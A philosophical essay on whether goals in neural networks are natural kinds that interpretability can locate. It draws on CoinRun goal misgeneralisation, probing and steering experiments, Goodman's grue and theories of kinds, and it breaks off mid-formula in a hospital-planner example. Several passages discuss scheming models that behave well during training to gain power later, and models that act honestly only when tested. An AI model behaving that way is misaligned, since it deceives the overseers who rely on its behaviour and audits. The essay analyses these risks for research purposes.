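# Are goals and values in neural networks natural kinds that interpretability can find?

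## What it would mean to find a goal inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers adjusted by a training process, rather than from rules written by a programmer. People often describe networks as having goals, such as winning at chess or pleasing a user. Interpretability is the part of AI research that examines these numbers to work out how a network produces its behaviour, and some interpretability researchers hope to read a network's goals directly from them. Whether they can depends on what sort of category "goal" is. Some categories, which philosophers call natural kinds, reflect structure in the world, so facts about the members people have seen carry over to members they have not. Other categories only group things in a way that suits the people using them. Goals in neural networks could be either sort of category.

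### The CoinRun agent

In the video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely. Collecting the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The levels varied, so memorising a route would not have helped, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent (a network that takes actions) on levels where the coin could be anywhere the player could reach, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new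 situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the result on 50,000 levels. Their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moves or jumps right, without using any information from the screen. They think the small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to the coin would, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin.

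So what was the agent's goal? "Go right" is the natural answer, but the training levels fit at least four:

- collect the coin
- reach the end of the level
- get to the tall wall
- keep moving right

All four goals produce the same play as long as the coin sits by the wall at the end. The agent's behavior when the coin is moved counts against "collect the coin". To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving in that direction, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

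The goal "keep moving right" fits only one of the network's two outputs. It fits the actor, which picks the moves, but not the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses that estimate to evaluate the actor's choices. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent right.

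The answer is also sensitive to small changes in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random location in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent seek the coin anywhere in the level.

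Is "goal" even the right word? Langosco and colleagues have a formal test, which they adapted from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others, and it uses behaviour alone. Take a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a record of where the agent was and what it did. One hypothesis is that an agent pursuing some reward function $R$ produced it. The rival hypothesis is that a "device" produced it, a fixed policy $d$ with no objective. Each hypothesis gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over all the candidate reward functions or devices with prior weights $\eta$:

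$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

If the agent hypothesis is more probable on average in the new environment but the reward is still low, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. The sums are intractable for anything large, but the team could compute them for a small grid maze. There, a policy that walked to where the target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

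This is a sensible way to decide when it is useful to describe a network as having a goal. But it measures how well a goal summarises the network's actions, so two networks that act identically get identical scores even if their internals differ. Later work is similarly cautious. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, describes policies as behaving "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal". Supporting a stronger claim than "as if" requires examining the network's internals.

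### Reading a network

A network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input arrives as numbers (in CoinRun, the pixels of the screen). Each layer multiplies and adds these numbers and passes the results to the next layer, and the last layer's numbers determine the output, such as a probability for each available move. The multipliers, called weights, change step by step during training and stay fixed afterward. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works the same way with billions of weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Ordinary software then picks one at a time to form sentences.

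Researchers can't read a goal directly from a network's weights, so they use indirect methods. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a language model that was moving a piece across a grid towards a target square. From the activations they recovered a coarse map, with the approximate positions of the piece and the target, and the next several moves. The longer plans were easier to recover before the model had written out its reasoning. Afterwards, the activations held less information about the map and more about the next move. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

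Another approach is to break activations down into features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which do not decompose into simpler independent factors. Features rarely correspond to single neurons (each neuron is one number in a layer), since one neuron may respond to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of many neurons. They use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the network (the vehicle) and sometimes the thing in the world that it stands for (the content).

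CoinRun shows why the distinction matters for goals. Before the coin-moving experiments, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues analyzed their own CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision*. They found directions in one layer that responded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies, and traced how each raised or lowered the critic's estimate. Coins raised the estimate, but so, on one occasion, did a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall, which moved it from 95% to 98% for a single frame. The vehicle, the direction that responds to coins, is easy to identify. Its content could be "coin", "yellow thing by a wall" or "nearly finished", and the training data do little to distinguish these because every coin in the game lies at the end of the level.

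Finally, researchers can intervene on the network. In steering, they push the activations along some direction while the network runs and watch how its behaviour changes. Hilton and colleagues instead edited the weights to blind their agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other hazards hardly changed. This is much better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the feature affects the agent's behaviour.

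### Goals, rewards and instructions

A goal is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed. A value is a standing disposition to favour some kinds of outcome or conduct over others across many situations. For example, a chess player might have the goal of winning a particular game and value playing honestly in any game. Neither definition requires anything in particular to happen inside the system.

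Stricter definitions require a network to represent its goal internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) focuses on policies that consistently choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Its clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that uses one learned model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead and another to score the result. If the scoring model has learned a robust representation of good outcomes, one can locate the goal there. The CoinRun agent has no separate planner like this. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far networks like it plan implicitly in their weights, but they expect internally represented goals to become much more common as training pushes networks towards planning.

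A goal in either sense differs from the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. CoinRun's reward was correctly specified and given only for the coin, but the agent still went right. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* generalizes the point, arguing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that trained agents will not come to care primarily about the reward signal itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement may be over whether the target belongs to the training algorithm or to the network it produces. The algorithm can select for reward while the network heads for something else, which is roughly what happened in CoinRun.

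A goal is also different from an instruction in a prompt, the text that a user or developer gives a language model to work from. Arghal and colleagues told their model to reach the target square, but in some grids they also placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off the best route went towards the key. This may be partly because the prompt had explained what keys were for, but the instruction to reach the target was evidently not the only influence on the model's moves. A probe that recovers the target's location, meanwhile, recovers something the prompt supplied, and it would presumably recover a different location from a different prompt. That is a worthwhile finding about how the model keeps track of a task, but a value would have to persist when the prompt changed.

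### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether networks "really have" goals tend to run three questions together.

1. Are goals real? When someone says that a network's goal is to go right, does the sentence describe a structure in the network, or does it group the network's behaviour in a way that suits the observer?
2. Are goals projectible? A description is projectible if people can reliably extend it from the cases they have observed to new ones.
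3. Can anyone locate them by examining the network's internals?

A goal description can predict a system's behaviour well even if nothing in the system corresponds to that goal. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses Daniel Dennett's anecdote about a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to "get the queen out early". Cummins imagines several ways this could happen. In one, the program has mediocre tactics for controlling the centre, strong opponents exploit them, and bringing out the queen is then the only way to protect the knights. Cummins remarks that if anyone has the goal of drawing out the queen, it is the opponent. The prediction holds as long as the program keeps meeting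 strong opponents.

It can also go the other way, with a structure that researchers have located and that predicts badly. Hilton and colleagues' coin direction was there in the network, and it fed the critic's estimate in the way one would expect of an agent that was after coins. When other researchers ran that same network in levels with the coin moved, it went to the end like the rest and collected only the coins it ran into. (Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed.)

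In the remaining case, a disposition is real and projectible but too spread out to locate. Hilton and colleagues came close to finding one with the buzzsaws. Their edited agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, but the original agent lost 32.20% when the team made the buzzsaws invisible, so the edited network was still detecting them by some other route. Further editing never got past about 50% blindness without damaging other abilities. Dodging buzzsaws is about as robust a disposition as the agent has, but the feature that seemed to produce it was only partly responsible. A larger network could have a disposition towards, say, flattery that rests on thousands of small contributions, none of them worth labelling, and its users could still predict the flattery. How much there is to locate also depends on training. When Hilton and colleagues trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged between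 4% and 53% of the features interpretable, depending on the run and the judge. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%.

### Why the answer matters

Developers would like to audit models for objectives that the models' behaviour does not reveal. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on behaviour alone: a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with bad goals may behave well for as long as that serves them. But an audit that reads goals from a network's internals assumes that something stable is there to read. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject that assumption. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude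 that networks do not encode goals directly. This is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because the networks were tiny, raw weights are hard to interpret, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that the classifier may be at fault. But if they are right, an audit that finds no hidden goal would not be evidence that the model has none.

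## What makes a category a natural kind

"Collect the coin" and "keep moving right" both fitted every CoinRun training level, and both would have fitted a million more levels of the same design. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem with an example about emeralds. Philosophers have argued ever since about what separates descriptions that hold in new cases from those that fit only the old ones, and many of their answers involve natural kinds.

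### Grue

Some generalisations get no support from their instances, according to *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame. Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds, all of them green, and conclude that all emeralds are green, apparently because each one supports the generalisation. The notes therefore call this a false step.

Goodman's example is an invented word, "grue". For some future time $t$, an object is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. (Nothing has to change colour.) All thousand emeralds are grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But an emerald first examined after $t$ should be blue if all emeralds are grue, and green if all emeralds are green.

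The obvious complaint is that grue has a date hidden in it and green doesn't. Goodman's answer was that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" be the mirror image of grue, covering blue things that someone examines before $t$ and green things that nobody does. Writing $E$ for "someone examines it before $t$", the definitions run equally well in both directions:

$$\text{grue} = (E \wedge \text{green}) \vee (\neg E \wedge \text{blue}), \qquad \text{green} = (E \wedge \text{grue}) \vee (\neg E \wedge \text{bleen})$$

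Someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue". So we can't tell which word to trust from its fit to past data or the form of its definition.

More data will not necessarily help either. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the point to AI benchmarks. High scores on a set of legal questions might show "general legal reasoning", or only "answering legal questions about a supplied text". The two descriptions lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires live research, but more questions from the same template may never show which description is right. A test for which the descriptions lead to different predictions would help, but someone has to think of the rival description before they can build one.

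Goodman's solution was entrenchment, the rule that people should project the predicates they have often projected successfully before. This favors "green" over "grue", which has no such record. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that facts about entrenchment are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. A more practical difficulty for neural networks is that "wants", though about as entrenched as a predicate can be, became so because people applied it to one another and to animals. A hypothesis like grue could also be true of a network, whereas nobody seriously believes that emeralds are grue. For example, "behaves honestly" and "behaves honestly during tests" fit the same test results, and a developer can't dismiss the possibility that only the second is true.

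### Quine's reply

W. V. Quine answered Goodman in 1969 by appealing to similarity. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than two grue emeralds might, since one grue emerald could be green and the other blue. On Quine's view, projectible predicates are the ones that pick out things of a kind. People are born with a sense of similarity, which natural selection has shaped to match some of the real similarities, and science then corrects it. For example, sharing a colour seems important to people, but things of the same colour turn out to have little else in common. Quine expected mature sciences to replace the general notion of similarity with more specific measures, such as how recently two animals shared an ancestor.

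However, Quine's kinds are very broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) points out that positively charged things would form one, including a uranium nucleus and a balloon rubbed on a jumper. "Positively charged things repel one another" is a good induction, but it seems to rest on a single natural property, and most philosophers expect more of a kind than that.

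Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023), which surveys the main accounts and defends one of them, captures the extra requirement by defining projectibility. A predicate $P$ is projectible relative to another predicate $Q$ if "x is $P$" legitimately supports an inductive inference to "x is $Q$". If we know that something is beryllium, we can infer that it melts at 1560 K and a good deal else, whereas if we know only that it has a mass of one kilogram, we can infer only trivialities, such as that its mass is below two kilograms. Khalidi calls the properties of beryllium "sticky", and a theory of kinds has to explain this stickiness.

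Whether a goal description is projectible depends on $Q$, what we want to predict from it. "Keep moving right" is projectible relative to the CoinRun agent's next move, but not relative to the critic's estimate of future reward, which peaked just before the end wall.

None of this fully solves the grue problem. Khalidi concedes that someone could redefine enough other properties to make grue-like ones cluster too, and suspects that the challenge may have no satisfactory answer. Philosophers who theorize about kinds take the familiar properties for granted and ask why they cluster.

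### Essences

The traditional answer is that the members of a kind share an essence. Khalidi lists four conditions that essentialists place on essential properties, roughly in order of importance:

- every member of the kind has them, and anything that has them is a member
- the kind could not have lacked them
- they are intrinsic, so they do not depend on how a thing is related to other things
- they belong to its microscopic structure

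The properties people use to recognise a natural kind can differ from the ones that make something a member of it. Saul Kripke argued that if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that gold isn't yellow, not that there is no gold. But a yellow metal without atomic number 79 would not be gold, however much it looked like it. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but consists of a different molecule, "XYZ". Most people's intuition is that this liquid isn't water.

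Species are the standard problem for essentialism. No genetic sequence belongs to all and only the members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster*. And if an animal exactly like a cat evolved independently on a distant planet, most biologists would not count it as a cat, because it would have the wrong ancestors. Some essentialists respond by making ancestry the essence, which means giving up the requirement that essences be intrinsic. Others, such as Brian Ellis, keep the requirement and conclude that species are not natural kinds. Khalidi objects that Ellis's approach would disqualify most of the categories that scientists use, largely on the basis of intuition. Essentialism also lists the properties that all members of a kind must have without explaining what keeps those properties together.

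An essentialist would count having goal $G$ as a natural kind only if every system with $G$ shared some internal structure that no other system has. Networks that differ in size, design and training are unlikely to meet that requirement. If this were the only way to be a natural kind, goals would probably not qualify, but neither would species.

### Clusters and the mechanisms behind them

Richard Boyd proposed an alternative in the late 1980s, the homeostatic property cluster. On this view, a kind is a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Either some of the properties favour the presence of the others, or underlying mechanisms maintain them all. No single property is required for membership, and borderline cases are expected. Human height illustrates the homeostasis. A mutation or a malfunctioning pituitary gland occasionally produces someone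 over 2.5 metres tall, but people that tall tend to have serious disorders that often shorten their lives, so they leave fewer descendants and the range of human heights stays roughly the same.

Diseases fit the account well. According to de Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, a disease has a mechanism, its pathophysiology, that makes its symptoms, biological signature, response to treatment and prognosis tend to occur together. A doctor who recognises some of these can therefore predict the others. Psychiatric disorders fit it less neatly. In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) argue that these disorders have too many causes and too blurred a boundary to have essences, but that treating them as mere products of culture leaves out the physiological mechanisms that patients share.

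Kinds with many mechanisms are the hard case for Boyd's theory. Arctic cod and Antarctic notothenioid fish both make antifreeze proteins, but with different genes. X and Y chromosomes largely determine sex in humans, while temperature does in many reptiles. Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon (2015) argue from cases like these that Boyd's theory excludes functional kinds, whose members share a causal role but not necessarily a mechanism. Their own example is kinds of gene that biologists identify by their products. Different DNA sequences can yield the same product in different organisms, and one sequence can yield different products in different contexts. Boyd can reply that he never meant "mechanism" very strictly, and Ereshefsky and Reydon read him as allowing almost anything that causes properties to cluster repeatedly. This broad reading accommodates the counterexamples but makes the theory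 much less specific.

Carl Craver objects on different grounds that even where there are mechanisms, somebody has to choose which one to consult. *In Response to Craver* (2016) quotes his remark that investigators can "lump or split the same putative kind in different ways" depending on the choice. Craver thinks human interests also help determine when two mechanisms count as the same type and where one mechanism stops and the next begins. For example, two networks that both learned to chase coins belong to the same kind if the relevant mechanism is the training process that rewarded coin-chasing, but they may not if it is the circuitry that now detects coins and picks moves.

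Defenders of Boyd can say that a kind may rest on several mechanisms, so nobody has to choose just one. This helps with species, which depend on both interbreeding and natural selection, but it doesn't settle whether the two networks have the same goal, because their mechanisms support different groupings. It is better to accept part of Craver's conclusion, that what an investigator wants to predict affects which mechanism is relevant. The networks' history may matter most for predicting how they would respond to further training, while their circuitry matters most for predicting what happens when someone edits the coin detector. But once the investigator has chosen what to predict, which grouping predicts it better is a matter of fact.

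Matthew Slater would avoid the argument by not requiring a mechanism. In his account, a kind is a cluster of properties that is stable enough to support induction, whatever causes the stability. This may be enough for someone who only wants to forecast a network's behaviour, but it is less useful to someone who wants to alter the behaviour or know when the stability will end. Olivier Lemeire similarly objects that clustering may be enough for inductive inference but not for explanation.

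### Kinds as causal nodes

Khalidi keeps the focus on causes but doesn't require a homeostatic mechanism. In this account, a kind is a node in a causal network, a diagram of causes and effects. The node stands for core properties that give rise to many others under suitable background conditions. For example, an electron's mass, charge and spin explain why it attracts protons and why its path bends in an electric field. Thermostats also count as a kind. Some use a bimetallic strip and others a thermocouple, but they all switch a heater on and off as the temperature changes, and that causal role supports predictions about new thermostats.

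Electrons are also the difficult case here, because physicists know of nothing that causes an electron's mass, charge and spin to occur together. Khalidi replies that causal explanation may end at the most fundamental particles, or that physicists may yet find a deeper level. Either way, the difficulty is confined to fundamental physics and does not arise for goals.

Other critics think the account is too permissive, since any property that reliably causes one other property would qualify as a small kind. Khalidi accepts this and expects such kinds to be rare. Ereshefsky and Reydon think the account is too restrictive, because microbiologists classify bacteria by a set of measurements without claiming any causal basis. Lemeire answers that microbiologists who use that scheme call it pragmatic and even arbitrary, so it was never meant to identify natural kinds. This seems right, and a similar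 point applies to AI developers, who use some labels for a network's behaviour because they are convenient, not necessarily to identify natural kinds.

### Many legitimate classifications

Most of these accounts leave open how many correct classifications there are. John Dupré argues that there are countless ones, a view he calls promiscuous realism. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", although neither belongs to the botanists' genus *Lilium*. Dupré regards both the gardeners' grouping and the botanists' as legitimate, because each is based on real similarities that serve somebody's purposes. Biologists also define species in several ways, based on interbreeding or on ancestry, and get different boundaries depending on the definition they use.

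Kinds can also cut across one another. A lobster larva belongs with adult lobsters by ancestry and with honeybee larvae by stage of development. Neither group contains the other, and both support predictions. For example, larvae of very different species share adaptations for finding food.

The worry about Dupré's view is that if every purpose brings its own kinds, realism becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that people invent them all. Anjan Chakravartty argues that liberal accounts of kinds do collapse into that claim. Khalidi's causal requirement is a partial defence, because people's interests determine which groupings they look for but not whether the members of a grouping share causal properties. Khalidi (2024), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Natural Kinds*, gives the example of things that are both round and green, such as Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. Someone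 might have a use for that category, but they could not infer anything else about a thing from its being round and green.

Under pluralism, "goal" could also fail to be a natural kind while narrower categories succeed. Some philosophers of psychology doubt that memory as a whole is a natural kind but think that episodic memory (memory for events) and semantic memory (memory for facts) may each be one. Perhaps "goal" likewise covers two different kinds of thing an agent does, planning a route to a target and reacting to whatever is on the screen.

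### Whether trained networks can contain natural kinds

Neural networks are engineered, and a tradition going back to Aristotle denies that artefacts form real kinds. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) sets out the argument. Lawlike principles determine when a mammoth starts and stops existing. According to this tradition, artefacts have no such principles and depend instead on human intentions. Their function can't supply the principles, because it is unclear whether a folded chair, which nobody can sit on, is still a chair. Their material can't either, because if an artefact had to keep exactly the same parts, a ship would stop existing whenever a repair replaced one of them.

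Several philosophers have replied that some artefacts are better candidates for natural kinds than chairs are. E. J. Lowe points to clocks and engines, where engineering principles govern how the parts work together, much as biological principles govern an organism's organs. Hilary Kornblith holds that two artefacts belong to the same kind mostly because they perform the same function. Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas combine function with an operational principle, and Ferrario applies their idea to AI. Ferrario counts two systems as the same kind if they have the same technical function, such as predicting individuals' credit risk, and uses a system's trustworthiness to decide whether it is still the same system after retraining.

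These replies may well establish that there are real kinds of AI system. They don't establish much about goals, because they classify a system by the job its designers gave it, which for the CoinRun agent was collecting coins.

Synthetic chemicals are a closer comparison. Rutherfordium is an element that exists only because physicists make it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a good candidate for a natural kind. It treats bismuth germanate, an entirely synthetic compound used in particle detectors, as a less certain case. Although people make rutherfordium, they didn't decide which of its properties go together. The idea that a category is natural would be threatened only if people decided where the category begins and ends, not merely because they made the things in it.

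Training also resembles breeding more than clockmaking. Breeders produced the domestic dog by choosing which animals to mate, without designing its nervous system, and Khalidi counts dogs as a real kind. Similarly, developers choose the data and the reward, but the training process sets the weights. Whatever structure forms in the network is there to discover, and it may surprise the developers.

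Labels can change what they describe. Ian Hacking describes a looping effect in which people react to how others classify them, and the classification then has to be revised. Something similar can happen to networks even if they aren't aware of the label. If developers label some behaviour flattery and train against it, the next version of the network may flatter in ways the old label doesn't cover. Khalidi argues that such kinds can be real as long as their members share causal properties. But findings about them may go out of date.

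### Three tests

The accounts disagree about what a natural kind ultimately is, but between them they suggest three things to check before treating a category as one:

- Projection: do some properties in the cluster predict others in new cases?
- Common cause: does one mechanism produce the cluster?
- Independence: do different methods return the same grouping?

Projection is the least controversial criterion, since nearly everyone agrees that natural kinds support induction. But Goodman's argument implies that a test of projection needs more than unseen cases. It should include some cases where rival descriptions make different predictions, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

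The common-cause test comes from Boyd, and objections to his account limit what we can conclude when a category fails it. Thermostats fail as a group because their mechanisms differ, but each individual thermostat passes, so it makes sense to apply the test within one network, using causal experiments, before comparing networks. If one mechanism is responsible for several properties, disrupting it should disrupt them together. If each property can change without the others changing, the cluster may be a coincidence of the training environment. A category that covers several mechanisms may still be a functional kind, but the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that findings about some members of such a category don't extend reliably to the others. His example was jade, a single name for two different minerals.

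The idea of independence comes from psychology, where researchers worry about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If intelligence is defined as whatever an IQ test measures, the test can't be wrong, but nobody can learn anything about intelligence from it either. Khalidi's remedy is an "independent handle", which means that the thing being measured should have other properties that the test doesn't measure. Similarly, the output of a probe trained to detect a goal should agree with evidence that could have contradicted it, such as behaviour in unfamiliar settings or the results of a causal experiment. Reynolds warns that evidence can look independent when it actually depends on shared data or a shared model lineage. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since two methods may be tracking different kinds that overlap, as the categories of larvae and lobsters do. But if researchers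 claim that each method has found the same goal, at least one of those claims is wrong.

A natural kind need not recur across different neural networks. Khalidi does require a kind to recur, so the Andromeda Galaxy and the French Revolution are not kinds, but the recurrences can share an origin. A species arises once, and its members resemble one another because each generation copies the last. Similarly, a goal structure might operate in thousands of situations inside one network, and in every copy of that network, without appearing in any separately trained network. It could pass all three tests in that network and support good predictions about it. But it would not support inferences about other networks, so an auditor would have to start again with each new model. Conversely, a structure might appear in many networks because they learned from the same data, yet would not help much in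 predicting what any of them will do.

### What should cluster under "has goal G"

De Canson's list for diseases suggests how to fill in the cluster for a goal. If "this network has goal $G$" describes a kind of internal state, at least four properties should tend to occur together:

- Choices. Among options it has not met in training, the network picks those that lead to $G$, including when $G$ is no longer in its usual place or company.
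- Persistence around obstacles. When something blocks the usual route, the network finds another.
- An internal representation. Some part of the activations varies with $G$ itself, and not merely with things that accompanied $G$ during training.
- Response to steering. Changing that representation changes the choices and the detours together, in the direction one would predict, while leaving unrelated abilities mostly alone.

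Each property should make the others more likely. Under the projection test, someone who has seen only the network's choices and detours should be able to predict that a representation exists, and someone who has found the representation should be able to predict the network's choices in new settings. The common-cause test fails if an intervention shifts the choices but leaves the detours aimed at the old target. The independence test fails if a probe and a steering experiment identify different goals.

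Real cases will often be partial failures. One example is the hypothesis that the CoinRun agent had the goal of reaching the end wall. The agent's moves in ordinary levels fit this hypothesis, and so does the critic's value estimate. But the cluster did not hold in levels with a permeable wall, where the actor's choices no longer matched the representation that was supposed to go with them. The hypothesis therefore fails as a claim about one internal state that both guides the moves and sets the value estimate. "Goes to the end of the level" is still an excellent summary of what the agent does in ordinary levels, and Daniel Dennett would call it a real pattern.

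## Whether goals cause behaviour or only summarise it

"Goes to the end of the level" describes what the CoinRun agent usually does but doesn't name a cause. Goal realists think a goal is an internal state that comes before behaviour and explains it. Goal reductionists think talk of goals is only a way of categorising patterns of behaviour. Both labels come from Belrose and Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which defends reductionism.

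### The goal slot

Realists can point to a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper is about networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning they search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". In such a network, the goal would be whatever does the scoring. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the system's behavioural objective, which is what the system appears to be pursuing to an outside observer.

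In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith says that some writers talk as though a stronger version of this picture were true. In this version, a model has a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot", and changing the contents of the slot immediately turns the same engine towards a new goal. A thermostat does work like this. If someone turns the dial from 18 to 21 degrees, the same switch and heater start working towards 21.

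Carlsmith does not fully endorse the picture of a system's goals as separable from the engine that pursues them. He treats separability as a rather unclear matter of degree, with humans probably somewhere in the middle. But people can take on a new task, work out how to do it, and often do a decent job the first time. Carlsmith expects AI systems that match humans across many tasks to have a similarly reusable engine.

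### Counting goals

The dispute grew out of an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because a great many goals could lead a model to scheme, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit every example is

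$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers on the other pairs, but the network learned to add anyway.

Getting from a count to a probability requires something like the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle leads to contradictions when people divide the possibilities in different ways, so the philosopher Michael Huemer would apply it only to explanatorily fundamental variables. If goals explain behaviour, Huemer's rule might allow us to spread probability evenly over goals without also spreading it evenly over ways of answering sums. Goal realism would then defend the argument about scheming against the comparison with addition.

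Belrose later called the case against goal realism "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference. Carlsmith sees little reason to accept Huemer's rule. Goal realism could therefore be true even if counting goals gives no evidence about what training will produce.

### What a separate goal would cost

Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a separate slot and engine. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules. Their essay also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal has to keep information that its current goal doesn't require and can't take shortcuts that work for only one goal. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the agent only ever had to go to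 the right-hand end, so an ability to go elsewhere on request would have been wasted.

The main reply is that a general method can take up less space than a collection of special ones. Hubinger and colleagues argue that some tasks require complex behaviour while training favours simple algorithms, and that a search procedure may be the most compact way to meet both demands. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) develops the idea with route-finding. One algorithm can handle any start and any destination. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can begin by looking for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, a smaller problem of the same type. Storing a separate route for every journey between 1,000 cities would take 999,000 entries, whereas the algorithm needs only a road map.

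It is unclear how strong this reply is. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to recognise such procedures, says "we don't even know what 'search' is". Carlsmith finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague". Commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, Wentworth tentatively doubted that general-purpose search was the compact option in the architectures of the time. But Wentworth also pointed out that a system trained as a whole can still develop separate parts, as organisms became very modular even though evolution acted on them as wholes.

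Millidge's argument is persuasive for a network with one task, but less so for a language model that has to handle thousands, because a reusable engine would then save more resources than it used. However, the goal slot in such a model might mostly hold whatever the prompt asked for. The model could be very good at pursuing the goals users give it without having any standing goal of its own.

### The hospital planner

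Belrose and Pope argue that even if a network did contain an explicit objective, that objective might be a poor guide to its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system for planning operations, in which a language model proposes $N$ plans. A classifier trained on past plans estimates each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. Anyone who inspected this system would find an objective inside it, apparently "avoid lawsuits".

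But the plans come from the language model. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the language model proposes plan $x$ on a given try, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that another proposal would score worse than $x$. Any of the $N$ proposals could be $x$, and the other $N-1$ all have to score worse, so (ignoring ties) the system chooses $x$ with probability

$$q(x) = N\,p(x)\,r(x)^{N-1}$$

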